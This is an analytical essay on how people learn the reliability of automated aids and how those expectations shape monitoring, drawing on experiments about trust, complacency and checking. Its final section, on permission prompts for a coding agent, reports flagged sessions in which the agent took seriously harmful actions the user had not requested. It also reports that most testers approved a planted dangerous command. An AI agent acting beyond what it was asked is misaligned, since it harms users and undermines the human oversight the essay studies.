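The Bayesian benchmark is also less reliable than it looks, because it relies on answers to hypothetical questions. Many of those answers failed quality checks, for instance because they moved in the wrong direction, and the main analysis used only 3,430 updates. The remaining answers were probably noisy, and noise in the benchmark would pull the slope below 1 even for a perfect Bayesian. The slope also depends most on people who said a single answer would change their minds a lot, since they have the largest ideal steps. Some of the apparent conservatism may therefore arise because people overestimate how much one answer will move them.

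### Carrying an expectation to the next task

Operators can also be slow to drop an old expectation when the task changes. People whose expectations were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with expectations 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because they assume that a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task.

Much of this apparent carry-over between tasks could come from lasting differences between people. People who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of general trust in automation had initial expectations about 8 points higher. A trusting person may therefore end one task and start the next with high expectations even if nothing carries over. Comparing each person only with themselves reduced the estimated carry-over from 3 points to 0.4, which was no longer statistically significant.

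That comparison probably overcorrects and understates how much expectations carry over between tasks. Each person contributed only two transitions, and someone who happened to start the second task with a high expectation would tend to finish it with one too. This makes their expectation at the start of the third task look low by comparison.

The random task order provides better evidence of carry-over between tasks. For every additional 10 points of AI accuracy on one task, people's initial expectation for the next was about 0.9 points higher. Coming from the 90% task instead of the 30% task would therefore add about 5 points. Differences between people can't easily explain this effect, so some carry-over seems real, though modest. The effect could still partly reflect the tasks themselves, since the grammar task was always the one with 30% accuracy.

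I doubt that starting afresh is the right ideal here.

The assistant was the same throughout, and a user could reasonably expect a system that does well at one task to do well at another. In this experiment, its accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the next, but participants had no way to know that. People do seem to discount old experience when they have a reason to, as in the face-box study, where participants heard that the model had been updated.

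### Reports that did not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of reported expectations had not changed from the previous report, and another 9% had changed by less than 5 points. The slope was 0.494 across all reports in this analysis, but 0.949 among those that had moved.

It is tempting to conclude that people ignore most outcomes and respond almost perfectly to the rest. But selecting only the reports that moved removes every case of no response, which tends to raise the slope whatever people are thinking. Suppose each of four errors should lower an operator's expectation by 4 points, and their belief actually falls by 2 points each time. If they only bother to move the slider once the difference reaches 4 points, the results look like this:

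| Error | Ideal change | Change in belief | Change in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

The two reports that changed match the ideal exactly, even though the operator's belief always moved at half the ideal rate. Biswas and colleagues therefore present the 0.949 as a description of the reports, not as evidence of near-Bayesian learning.

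People's expectations can change without their reports changing. For example, suppose a perfect Bayesian starts at 80%, with a prior worth 10 observations, and sees ten correct answers in a row. Their expectation rises after every answer and ends at 90%, but if they round to the nearest 5%, their report changes only twice. The effort of changing a report also matters, as Forsgren and colleagues found when they made their slider harder to move.

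Rounding is a less convincing explanation for people who never changed a report in all 30 trials. Their expectations started an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy on each task and were still 29.5 points away at the end. Among everyone else, the average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points. The outcomes were about equally surprising for both groups, so the people who never changed a report had about as much reason to change one. They may have learned nothing, or they may have stopped caring about the slider. Testing whether they changed how often they let the AI answer could help show which, but the reanalysis did not model reports and choices together.

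### How much evidence a change requires

Some slowness is justified because a short run of outcomes says little about reliability. Suppose an operator knows that the classifier used to be 90% reliable and wants to know whether it has dropped to 75%. They are willing to raise a false alarm 5% of the time and want an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The standard approximation for the number of labels they need is

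*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

where *p*₀ is the old reliability and *p*₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.90 and 0.75, the answer is about 33.

In practice, the operator could treat seven or more errors in 33 labels as a sign of trouble. A 90% reliable classifier would make that many errors about 4% of the time, and a 75% reliable one about 75% of the time. (This misses the 80% target slightly because errors come in whole numbers.)

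The size of the drop makes an enormous difference:

| Reliability falls from 90% to | Labels needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 60% | 10 |
| 75% | 33 |
| 85% | 250 |

An operator who takes a few dozen labels to notice a 15-point drop is therefore about as fast as the evidence allows. These figures are optimistic, since they assume the operator knows the old reliability, knows when to start counting and learns whether every label was right. By contrast, the participants who used the AI assistant had enough evidence in ten trials to tell 90% from 60%, so a large error at the end of a task is harder to explain by a lack of evidence.

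Operators are also right to keep expecting occasional failures after a long perfect record, though they may look slow to learn. If a system fails independently 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 300 runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 flawless runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore still about 1%. For a classifier that labels 400 ships in a shift, that rate would mean an average of four errors per shift.

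Operators who remember more of an automated system's past performance are less likely to overreact to chance errors, but their trust recovers more slowly. Raeth and Reising illustrated this by extending Lee and Moray's equation to simulated pilots. One pilot gave weight to a long stretch of past performance, and the other reacted mostly to the latest events. After seven faults, trust had fallen to 19% of its maximum for the pilot with the longer memory and to 14% for the other, but the first pilot took about 17 minutes longer to get back to 90%. These figures come from assumptions about how pilots remember, not from measurements of real pilots.

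### When a lag is costly

Revising expectations more slowly than an ideal learner matters only if it changes what the operator does. In the AI assistant study, people who expected the AI to be more reliable were only slightly more likely to let it answer. With the fitted coefficient of about 1.8, expecting 72.5% reliability instead of 65% would raise the chance of letting it answer from 50% to about 53%.

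Even when a lag changes the decision, it may waste little time. If checking a label takes one minute, as in the earlier example, and correcting a wrong one takes three, checking is worthwhile when the expected reliability is below 67%. An ideal learner who expects 65% would check, but a half-rate learner who expects 72.5% would not. If the true figure is 65%, an unchecked label requires an average of 1.05 minutes of correction, compared with 1 minute for checking, so the mistake wastes three seconds per label.

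When reliability collapses suddenly, however, operators who learn slowly waste much more time. If reliability falls from 90% to 30%, each unchecked label loses the operator an average of 2.1 minutes, which is 1.1 minutes more than if they had checked it. With a learning rate of 0.03, their expectation would take about 17 labels to fall below 67%, and they would waste about 19 minutes. With a learning rate of 0.2, it would take 3 labels, and they would waste about 3 minutes. Even three unchecked labels might be too many if one wrong label could cause a collision.

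### Sharp reactions and slow averages

People who are slow to learn a system's overall reliability often react strongly to its latest output, as they did in the vessel experiments. Both can happen because later outcomes can undo most of a strong reaction. An operator might lower their expectation from 80% to 65% after an error, then raise it to 79% after the next correct label. After two large changes, their expectation is only one percentage point below where it started. A researcher will find this operator volatile when comparing successive ratings, but may find them slow to change when averaging the ratings over 40 labels.

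The pasteuriser equation and the two-kernel rule both produce the same pattern, with a steep fall in trust after a fault and a large rebound on the next trial. The AI assistant data look similar for a different reason. Only a third of the reports changed, but those changed as if the learning rate were about 0.19, so occasional large changes produced a modest average response.

This combination should make people quick to notice a collapse in reliability but slow to notice a slight decline. When a system is wrong 70% of the time, new errors arrive before the reaction to the last one has worn off, so expectations stay low. If the error rate rises only from 10% to 15%, correct outputs keep restoring the old expectation. Consistent with this prediction, the no-learning model in the vessel experiments described far more people when reliability dropped slightly than when it collapsed.

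## Why failures weigh more than successes

One failure usually lowers trust in automation by more than one success raises it. In Lee and Moray's pasteuriser experiment, trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply when one failed. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found the same imbalance in a supervisory control task with an aid that identified faults. The imbalance alone doesn't show that operators are biased, although researchers often call it a negativity bias.

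### What surprise alone predicts

Suppose the ship-checker expects the classifier to be right 80% of the time. A wrong label then produces a prediction error of 0.8, and a correct label produces an error of 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both outcomes, the expectation falls by 8 percentage points after a wrong label and rises by 2 after a correct one. The failure changes the expectation more because its prediction error is four times as large.

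An operator who follows Bayes' rule and believes that reliability is fixed has to react like this. If they thought the next label would lower their expectation on average, they should have lowered it already. The possible rise and the possible fall must therefore balance:

*r* × rise = (1 − *r*) × fall

If *r* is the operator's current expectation of reliability, the fall in expectation after a failure should be *r*/(1 − *r*) times the rise after a success. The fall should be 4 times the rise at 80%, 9 times at 90%, and equal to it at 50%. An operator who expects reliability below 50% should react more to successes.

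An operator who raised their expectation after each success by as much as they lowered it after each failure would overestimate the automation's reliability. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, their expectation would rise four times for every time it fell, until they expected it to be perfect.

### Separate weights for success and failure

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) modified the counting rule to allow for an imbalance beyond this. Trust is still α/(α + β), where α tallies successes and β tallies failures, but each success adds *w*⁺ to α and each failure adds *w*⁻ to β. The two weights can differ.

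The table starts from tallies of 8 and 2 and gives each success a weight of 1.

| | Failure weight 1 | Failure weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| After one failure | 8/11 = 73% | 8/13 = 62% |
| After 4 more successes | 12/15 = 80% | 12/17 = 71% |
| After 12 more successes | 20/23 = 87% | 20/25 = 80% |

With equal weights, four successes undo one failure. With a failure weight of 3, it takes twelve, and an operator who avoids the system after a failure may never see them. In general, the number needed is

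[*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [*w*⁻/*w*⁺]

Surprise accounts for the first factor, which is 4 here. Only the second factor, which triples the number, needs another explanation.

Unequal weights also cause an error that further observation does not correct. If a system's reliability stays at *R*, trust settles at *Rw*⁺/(*Rw*⁺ + (1 − *R*)*w*⁻). When failures weigh three times as much as successes, that is 57% for an 80% reliable system and 75% for a 90% reliable one. This could be one reason people tend to underrate imperfect automation.

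Guo and Yang fitted the model to ratings from 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones in an experiment published in 2017. Participants steered the drones and checked their pictures for threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. The drones' threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The failure weight was generally larger than the success weight. Using ratings from the first 10 trials and every tenth trial after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation.

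The larger failure weight is weaker evidence of an asymmetry than it seems, because the weights also determine where trust settles. Someone who rarely gives high ratings might settle on a trust rating of 57 out of 100 after using an 80% reliable detector. Their failure weight would then be about three times their success weight, even if each failure barely changed their rating.

The model also didn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang distinguish "Bayesian decision makers", whose ratings it predicted well, from "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", who reported very little trust throughout. The first label is not strictly accurate, since a Bayesian would not give failures extra weight. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a decision tree that predicts a person's type with 70% accuracy. Its usefulness depends on how common each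 type is. If 70% of people were Bayesian decision makers, guessing that type every time would be just as accurate.

People didn't always give failures more weight in the moving-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers. Their general expectation of an overconfident AI had a learning rate of 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. For an underconfident AI, the rates were 0.14 and 0.51. These rates already take surprise into account, so a fixed tendency to dwell on failures can't explain the reversal. People seem to have learned more from whichever outcome showed the AI's confidence to be misleading.

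### Forty recognition trials

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured the effect of individual successes and failures more directly. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, a task meant to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended one of the pictures, and they gave a final answer. After learning whether it was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how reliable it was.

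| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

The two missing combinations, in which people went against an aid that agreed with them, almost never occurred.

When both of a person's answers were wrong, a failure by the aid moved trust 2.6 times as far as a success (4.2 points against 1.6). When both were right, a failure moved trust 3.1 times as far. These differences are fairly large, at 0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). But if the trust ratings are read as percentages, an unbiased operator who expected 75% reliability would also adjust three times as far after a failure as after a success. Average trust after the last trial was 57, 74 and 82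 in the three groups, so the greater surprise of a failure could account for most or all of the difference.

Yang and colleagues found that an aid's reliability had no significant effect on how much trust changed, which fits this explanation less well. A success should raise an unbiased operator's expectation about three times as much if the aid is 70% reliable as if it is 90% reliable, because it is three times as surprising. However, the study split 75 people between three groups, which may be too few to detect an effect.

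They also looked for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. In their example, a medical system wrongly tells two patients they don't need a colonoscopy. One has the test anyway, and it saves his life, while the other goes without and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake both times, but the second patient is likely to judge the system more harshly.

Among people whose first answer was right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right (*d* = 0.36). After a correct recommendation, the final outcome made no significant difference to trust. However, participants chose whether to follow the aid, and those who gave up a correct answer for its wrong one may have trusted it more at that moment. The mistake would then have surprised them more, which could explain the larger drop without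 any outcome bias.

They also tested for a contrast effect, in which people's trust in the aid shifts when they compare its performance with their own. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points if the person's own first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 if it had been right (*d* = 0.53). A wrong recommendation that led to a wrong final answer lowered trust by 5.0 points if the first answer had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong, but this effect was smaller and not quite significant (*d* = 0.24, *p* = .07).

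The contrast effect, which Yang and colleagues treat as irrational, could also reflect a reasonable inference about how hard each picture was. A picture that someone recognised unaided was probably easy, and an aid that fails on an easy picture looks less competent than one that fails on a hard one.

### Errors on easy tasks

Two experiments published in 2006 tested how people react when an automated aid makes errors they would not have made themselves. Participants used the aid to search for targets. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the other, its errors were either misses or false alarms, and they occurred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones.

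People whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people whose aid erred only on difficult trials. They also performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

An easy error can justify a large drop in expectations. Suppose a classifier is either good (right about 99% of easy ships and 70% of hard ones) or poor (80% and 55%), and the operator is initially 90% sure that it is good. Bayes' rule gives these results:

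| | Chance that the classifier is good | Expected accuracy on hard ships |
|---|---|---|
| Before any error | 90% | 68% |
| After an error on a hard ship | 86% | 68% |
| After an error on an easy ship | 31% | 60% |

An error on a ship that is hard to classify barely changes the operator's expectations, because even a good classifier makes many such errors. But an error on an easy ship makes the operator doubt the classifier on every kind of ship.

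This reasoning holds only if the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the machine, and often they aren't. A classifier might mislabel an obvious cargo vessel because of glare and still identify distant boats better than any person. In the first of the 2006 experiments, the aid that missed easy targets did not miss difficult ones, so its users became wary of it where it was most useful. The researchers recommend telling operators about an aid's specific limitations, so that they can judge when it is likely to outperform them.

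Operators may also react to an apparent error without learning the correct answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, examined cases in which the AI contradicted something a participant was already nearly certain of. After these contradictions, participants changed their judgement on the next task 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But these cases were concentrated among people who rarely changed their judgements anyway. With statistical controls, including for differences between participants, the gap shrank to less than 1 percentage point and was no longer significant. The distance people moved towards the AI's recommendation still dropped slightly.

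### Recovery in an automated car

Two driving-simulator experiments published in 2019 measured trust before and after a failure. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while riding in an automated car that overtook other vehicles on a motorway. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. Partway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them, signalling, slowing and stopping at the roadside.

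In the group with a malfunction, average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. In the group without a malfunction, it fell by only 0.11 at the same point. By the seventh manoeuvre, trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

Trust also fell when nothing had gone wrong. Before the malfunction, the car signalled all the drivers to take over because it had reached the limits of what it could handle. Average trust dropped from about 5.5 to 5.3 and then recovered. After another such request near the end, it dropped from about 5.9 to 5.5 and had fallen further by the last rating, one manoeuvre later. A car that hands over safely at its limits is working as designed, so these requests were no reason to expect more errors. Drivers may have learned from them that the car could handle fewer situations than they had thought.

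The recovery from the malfunction was faster than it would be if drivers gave successes and failures equal weight. With equal weighting, a driver who expected 90% reliability would need nine successes to undo a failure, but these drivers needed one manoeuvre. Each manoeuvre might have counted as several successes, since it came with a stretch of uneventful driving. Alternatively, much of the drop may have been a passing reaction to the car stopping.

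The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether a warning could prevent the drop. Some drivers learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the car's sensors and make it stop. They also experienced a malfunction during practice.

| | Before the malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
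| Explanation and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The informed drivers' trust did not fall significantly, and the warning had not significantly lowered it before the drive either. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this, because drivers in the first experiment also practised with a malfunction, without learning its cause, and their trust still fell. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, though, because each row of the table covers only 11 or 12 drivers.

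Telling drivers that the car sometimes stops for a white lorry might make them less surprised when it does. It might also let them attribute the failure to the lorry, which gives them no reason to expect less of the car on an empty road. Drivers who believe that machines are nearly perfect, and aren't told otherwise, have neither advantage.

### When reliability rises

If failures weigh too heavily, trust may not recover even when an unreliable system becomes reliable. An experiment published in 2024 tested this with 98 people, who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The ratio was 51 to 49, each image appeared for 1.2 seconds, and an automated aid gave its answer first. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

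Trust declined in both groups. In a follow-up with 49 new people, the aid started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that automation should be about 70% reliable when people start using it, because trust may not recover from a worse start.

That threshold is less certain than it sounds, because the researchers recruited the 70% group separately instead of assigning people at random. This group also trusted its aid less than the 50% group did in the first block, so a worse first impression can't fully explain why trust later fell in the 50% group.

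Participants also never found out whether the aid was right, so they could only compare its answers with their own impressions of very difficult images. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone would agree with a 50% reliable aid on half the images and with a perfect aid on 70% of them. The perfect aid would still seem to be wrong 30% of the time. When trust fails to rise under these conditions, the cause may be poor evidence more than an unwillingness to forgive the aid's errors.

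Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the task with 80 people who answered before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. Trust did not change significantly in the group whose aid improved or in the group whose aid got worse. But when the aid disagreed with people's first answer, they became more likely to switch as it improved and less likely as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the two differed significantly from each other.

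People's final answers also became more accurate as the aid improved, but this doesn't show that they relied on it more. Someone who switched to the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements throughout would become more accurate as the aid improved, even without noticing the improvement.

Holland and Neyedli (2025) found in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* that trust didn't follow changes in an aid's reliability. They told 80 people the correct answer after every trial, which should have made the changes much easier to notice, but trust stayed level in both groups. It was higher throughout among people who had started with the perfect aid. They apparently kept much of that trust while the aid deteriorated to 50% reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that failures always do disproportionate damage to trust.

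### Expectations or feelings?

These ratings all measure trust, which depends on more than expectation. A rating may fall after a failure because the person expects more errors, or because they feel annoyed, let down or less safe.

The strongest reason to suspect that feelings matter is that the results change with the wording of the question. Participants in the vessel experiments estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be correct, and their estimates slowly followed reliability. Holland and Neyedli's participants also saw every correct answer, but they rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated system", and those ratings stayed level. The tasks and participants differed too, so the wording may not be the only cause. But people could well notice that an aid has improved and still not feel they can trust it.

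Outcome bias, if it is real, also suggests that failures weigh more because of how people feel about them. A wrong recommendation is the same evidence about an aid's accuracy whether or not the person followed it. People can reasonably dislike a harmful mistake more than a harmless one. They would be wrong only if the harm made them expect more errors.

Still, trust ratings clearly carry some information about expectations. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, final trust was higher when the aid was more reliable. In the driving experiments, drivers who considered the car more reliable generally trusted it more. But the researchers did not measure perceived reliability immediately before the malfunction, so it is unclear whether perceived reliability fell and recovered along with trust.

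The drone experiment could help to settle this, because participants rated both the drones' reliability and their own trust in them after every trial. Guo and Yang modelled only the trust ratings. If the same model fitted the trust ratings best with a larger weight for failures, but fitted the reliability ratings best with equal weights, failures would probably weigh more because of how people feel about errors, not because of how many they expect.

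## How expectations affect monitoring

An operator who expects few failures has little reason to look for them, so operators may check too little when they overestimate the automation's reliability and too much when they underestimate it.

### When a check is worth its cost

The earlier examples of checking labels follow a general rule. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong output goes through, and *C* the cost of checking it. If a check always finds the error, the operator should check when

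*pL* > *C*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose the ship-checker takes one minute to check a label, and a wrong label that goes through costs 12 minutes of later work. The threshold is 1/12, or about 8%. An operator who expects the classifier to be right 90% of the time should check every label, and one who expects 93% should check none. If the true figure is 90%, the second operator's 3-point error in calibration wastes 12 seconds per label, or 80 minutes over a shift of 400 labels. If a wrong label cost ten hours, both operators should check everything, and the same error would do no harm.

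Rare but serious failures are harder to plan for. Suppose someone supervising a coding agent takes ten seconds to read each command before it runs, and would need five hours to repair the damage from a dangerous one. Reading the commands saves time overall if more than 1 in 1,800 is dangerous. Someone who believes the rate is 1 in 1,000 should therefore read them all, while someone who believes it is 1 in 3,000 should read none. Experience does little to show who is right, because a run of 1,000 safe commands would occur 37% of the time at the higher rate and 72% of the time at the lower one.

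A check that catches only a fraction *d* of errors is worthwhile when *dpL* > *C*. A reader who would recognise only one in five dangerous commands should therefore read the commands only if more than 1 in 360 is dangerous.

When a fault persists until somebody notices it, as in a factory, the operator must decide how often to look. Let *f* be the number of faults per hour and *l* the loss for each hour that a fault goes unnoticed. If faults are rare, an operator who looks every *T* hours pays *C*/*T* per hour for looking and loses about *flT*/2 per hour to faults, since the average fault starts halfway between two looks. The total is lowest when

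*T* = √(2*C*/(*fl*))

If a fault occurs every ten hours, each hour it goes unnoticed loses 80 minutes of work, and each look takes one minute, the operator should look every half hour. An operator who thinks faults are four times rarer than they are will look once an hour, which raises the total time lost to faults and looking by 25%. Misjudging the fault rate therefore matters less when deciding how often to look than when choosing between checking every label and checking none.

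### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people watch automation less closely when its reliability never changes. In two experiments, forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults.

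Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and ran pumps to keep the fuel tanks at the right level, while automation monitored four meters and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. If the automation missed one, participants had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told them to focus on the two manual tasks but also to supervise the automation, because it was not completely reliable.

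| Automation | Malfunctions it caught per block | Malfunctions left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups did not differ significantly in detecting automation failures in the first block, but they did in each of the other 11. The variable-reliability group detected over 80% of failures after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. The groups did about equally well on the manual tasks, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work. In the 1993 paper, people whose only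 task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

The average failure rate can't explain these results. The variable automation missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block, between the constant rates of two and seven, yet its operators detected more than either constant group. The two constant groups did not differ significantly in the share of malfunctions they detected, although each had only about six members.

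Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when automation's reliability is constant, people form a view of it early and then stop questioning it. But changing reliability also gives a reasonable operator more cause to check, because the last block's failure rate may no longer apply. A malfunction that went unnoticed disappeared after ten seconds, so people who rarely looked missed the evidence that they should look more. Someone who noticed two of seven failures and someone who noticed two of two had both seen two failures, so they could have had similar expectations of very different automation. The 1992 report includes no ratings of expected reliability that would show whether they did.

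### The dispute over complacency

In 1976, a NASA manual for classifying aviation incidents defined complacency as self-satisfaction that can reduce vigilance and is based on an unjustified assumption that the system is working properly. A low detection rate doesn't show that the operator was self-satisfied or that their assumption was unjustified.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article about safety investigations). An operator with several displays can't watch them all at once, and even the best schedule may leave gaps in which a failure comes and goes unseen. Someone who glanced at the meters in the flight simulation every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the ten-second malfunctions. Whether they looked too rarely depends on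 how much their other tasks would have suffered if they had looked more often. Moray and Inagaki therefore argued that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate. By the same standard, an operator who catches every failure may be checking more often than they should.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to apply this test. The model calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one task is automated, and assigns a penalty to other strategies. When the researchers applied it to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by this measure. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

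In the model, the optimal strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability, which seems to contradict the idea that operators should check more when they expect more failures. The reason may be that each malfunction is brief. If malfunctions last ten seconds, someone who checks every 20 seconds instead of every ten makes half as many checks and catches half as many malfunctions. If checking is worthwhile at all, checking every ten seconds is therefore best, and that could be true whether the automation misses two malfunctions per block or seven.

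Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey answered the critics in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They described complacency in terms of where operators direct their attention when manual tasks compete with an automated one, without assuming that operators are self-satisfied. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) also makes the assumption of self-satisfaction look unnecessary, since a computer simulation reproduced both the basic complacency effect and the benefit of variable reliability. However, describing where attention goes doesn't show that it should have gone elsewhere. To show that, researchers need to record what operators check and compare it with what they ought to check.

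### Training with failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) directly recorded how participants checked an automated aid. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed the results of 23. When a fault occurred, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking to display tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

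All the students heard that the aid might fail. During training, it caught all ten faults for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned of failures only | Warned and saw missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute when all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
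| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The large difference between the groups at the first missed fault had almost disappeared by the second. One real failure apparently made the untrained group about as watchful as training had made the others. The advantage of training is that operators experience their first failure when it can do no harm.

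The untrained group may still have reasoned well. By the tenth fault of the test, they had seen the aid catch 19 faults in a row. Under the counting rule, with a weak prior of one imagined success and one imagined failure, they should have expected it to miss the next fault about 5% of the time. The trained group had seen two misses in 19, so they should have expected a miss about 14% of the time. A general warning that the aid might fail was no substitute for seeing it miss faults, perhaps because the warning gave no failure rate.

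Training with missed faults had no effect on how people checked diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify one. At the end, 74% of participants carried out the wrong repair, with almost equal numbers from each group. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had found the reverse in an earlier experiment. Participants who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not check more when the aid was silent. Operators seem to learn about the particular kind of failure they see, so training needs to include failures of each function.

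The recordings support both sides of the dispute over complacency. People who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it, so insufficient checking seems to matter. But a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading that could have shown it was wrong. They misinterpreted what they saw, and it would have been unfair to call that complacency. Requiring people to look at every relevant reading is also a stricter standard than Moray and Inagaki's, because it doesn't account for the time checking takes from other tasks.

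### Permission prompts for a coding agent

Data from AI agents show how people supervise automation in everyday work, but they usually don't show which outputs were wrong. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits a programmer's files and runs commands. For much of its history, it asked permission by default before each such action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

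Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex, and that the rejected plans suggest closer scrutiny, but the rates alone can't establish either. If 97% of commands are acceptable, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, so they may reject one only because they want something different. Researchers can treat an approval rate as evidence of poor checking only if they know which requests people should have refused.

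Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt, partway through each session, displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

Testers may have learned to expect safe commands. If a tester's initial expectation counted as much as 20 prompts of experience, 50 safe prompts would reduce the danger they expected to 20/70, or 29%, of its original level. The share of testers who didn't approve the command fell from 17% to 5%, a similar proportional drop, although nobody has shown that vigilance declines in proportion to expected danger. Learning can't explain why five in six people approved the command even early on, unless they already strongly expected the agent to be safe.

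Fatigue would produce the same decline. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some testers a break, which should restore attention without changing what they expect. They could also show others an occasional dangerous prompt and tell them afterwards that it was dangerous, which should change what they expect without reducing the work. The decline may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic does not report choosing its position at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

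Low stakes might explain why so few testers refused at any stage. They worked in a special environment, not on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened little that they cared about. When *L* is small enough, approving without reading is a sensible way to save time. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have encouraged care, but they didn't know that the evaluation was about permission prompts. People protecting their own work would probably catch more destructive commands.

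Some evidence of poor checking comes from outside the test environment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where an automated check replaces most approval prompts. But flagged sessions are not typical, and the people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who didn't.

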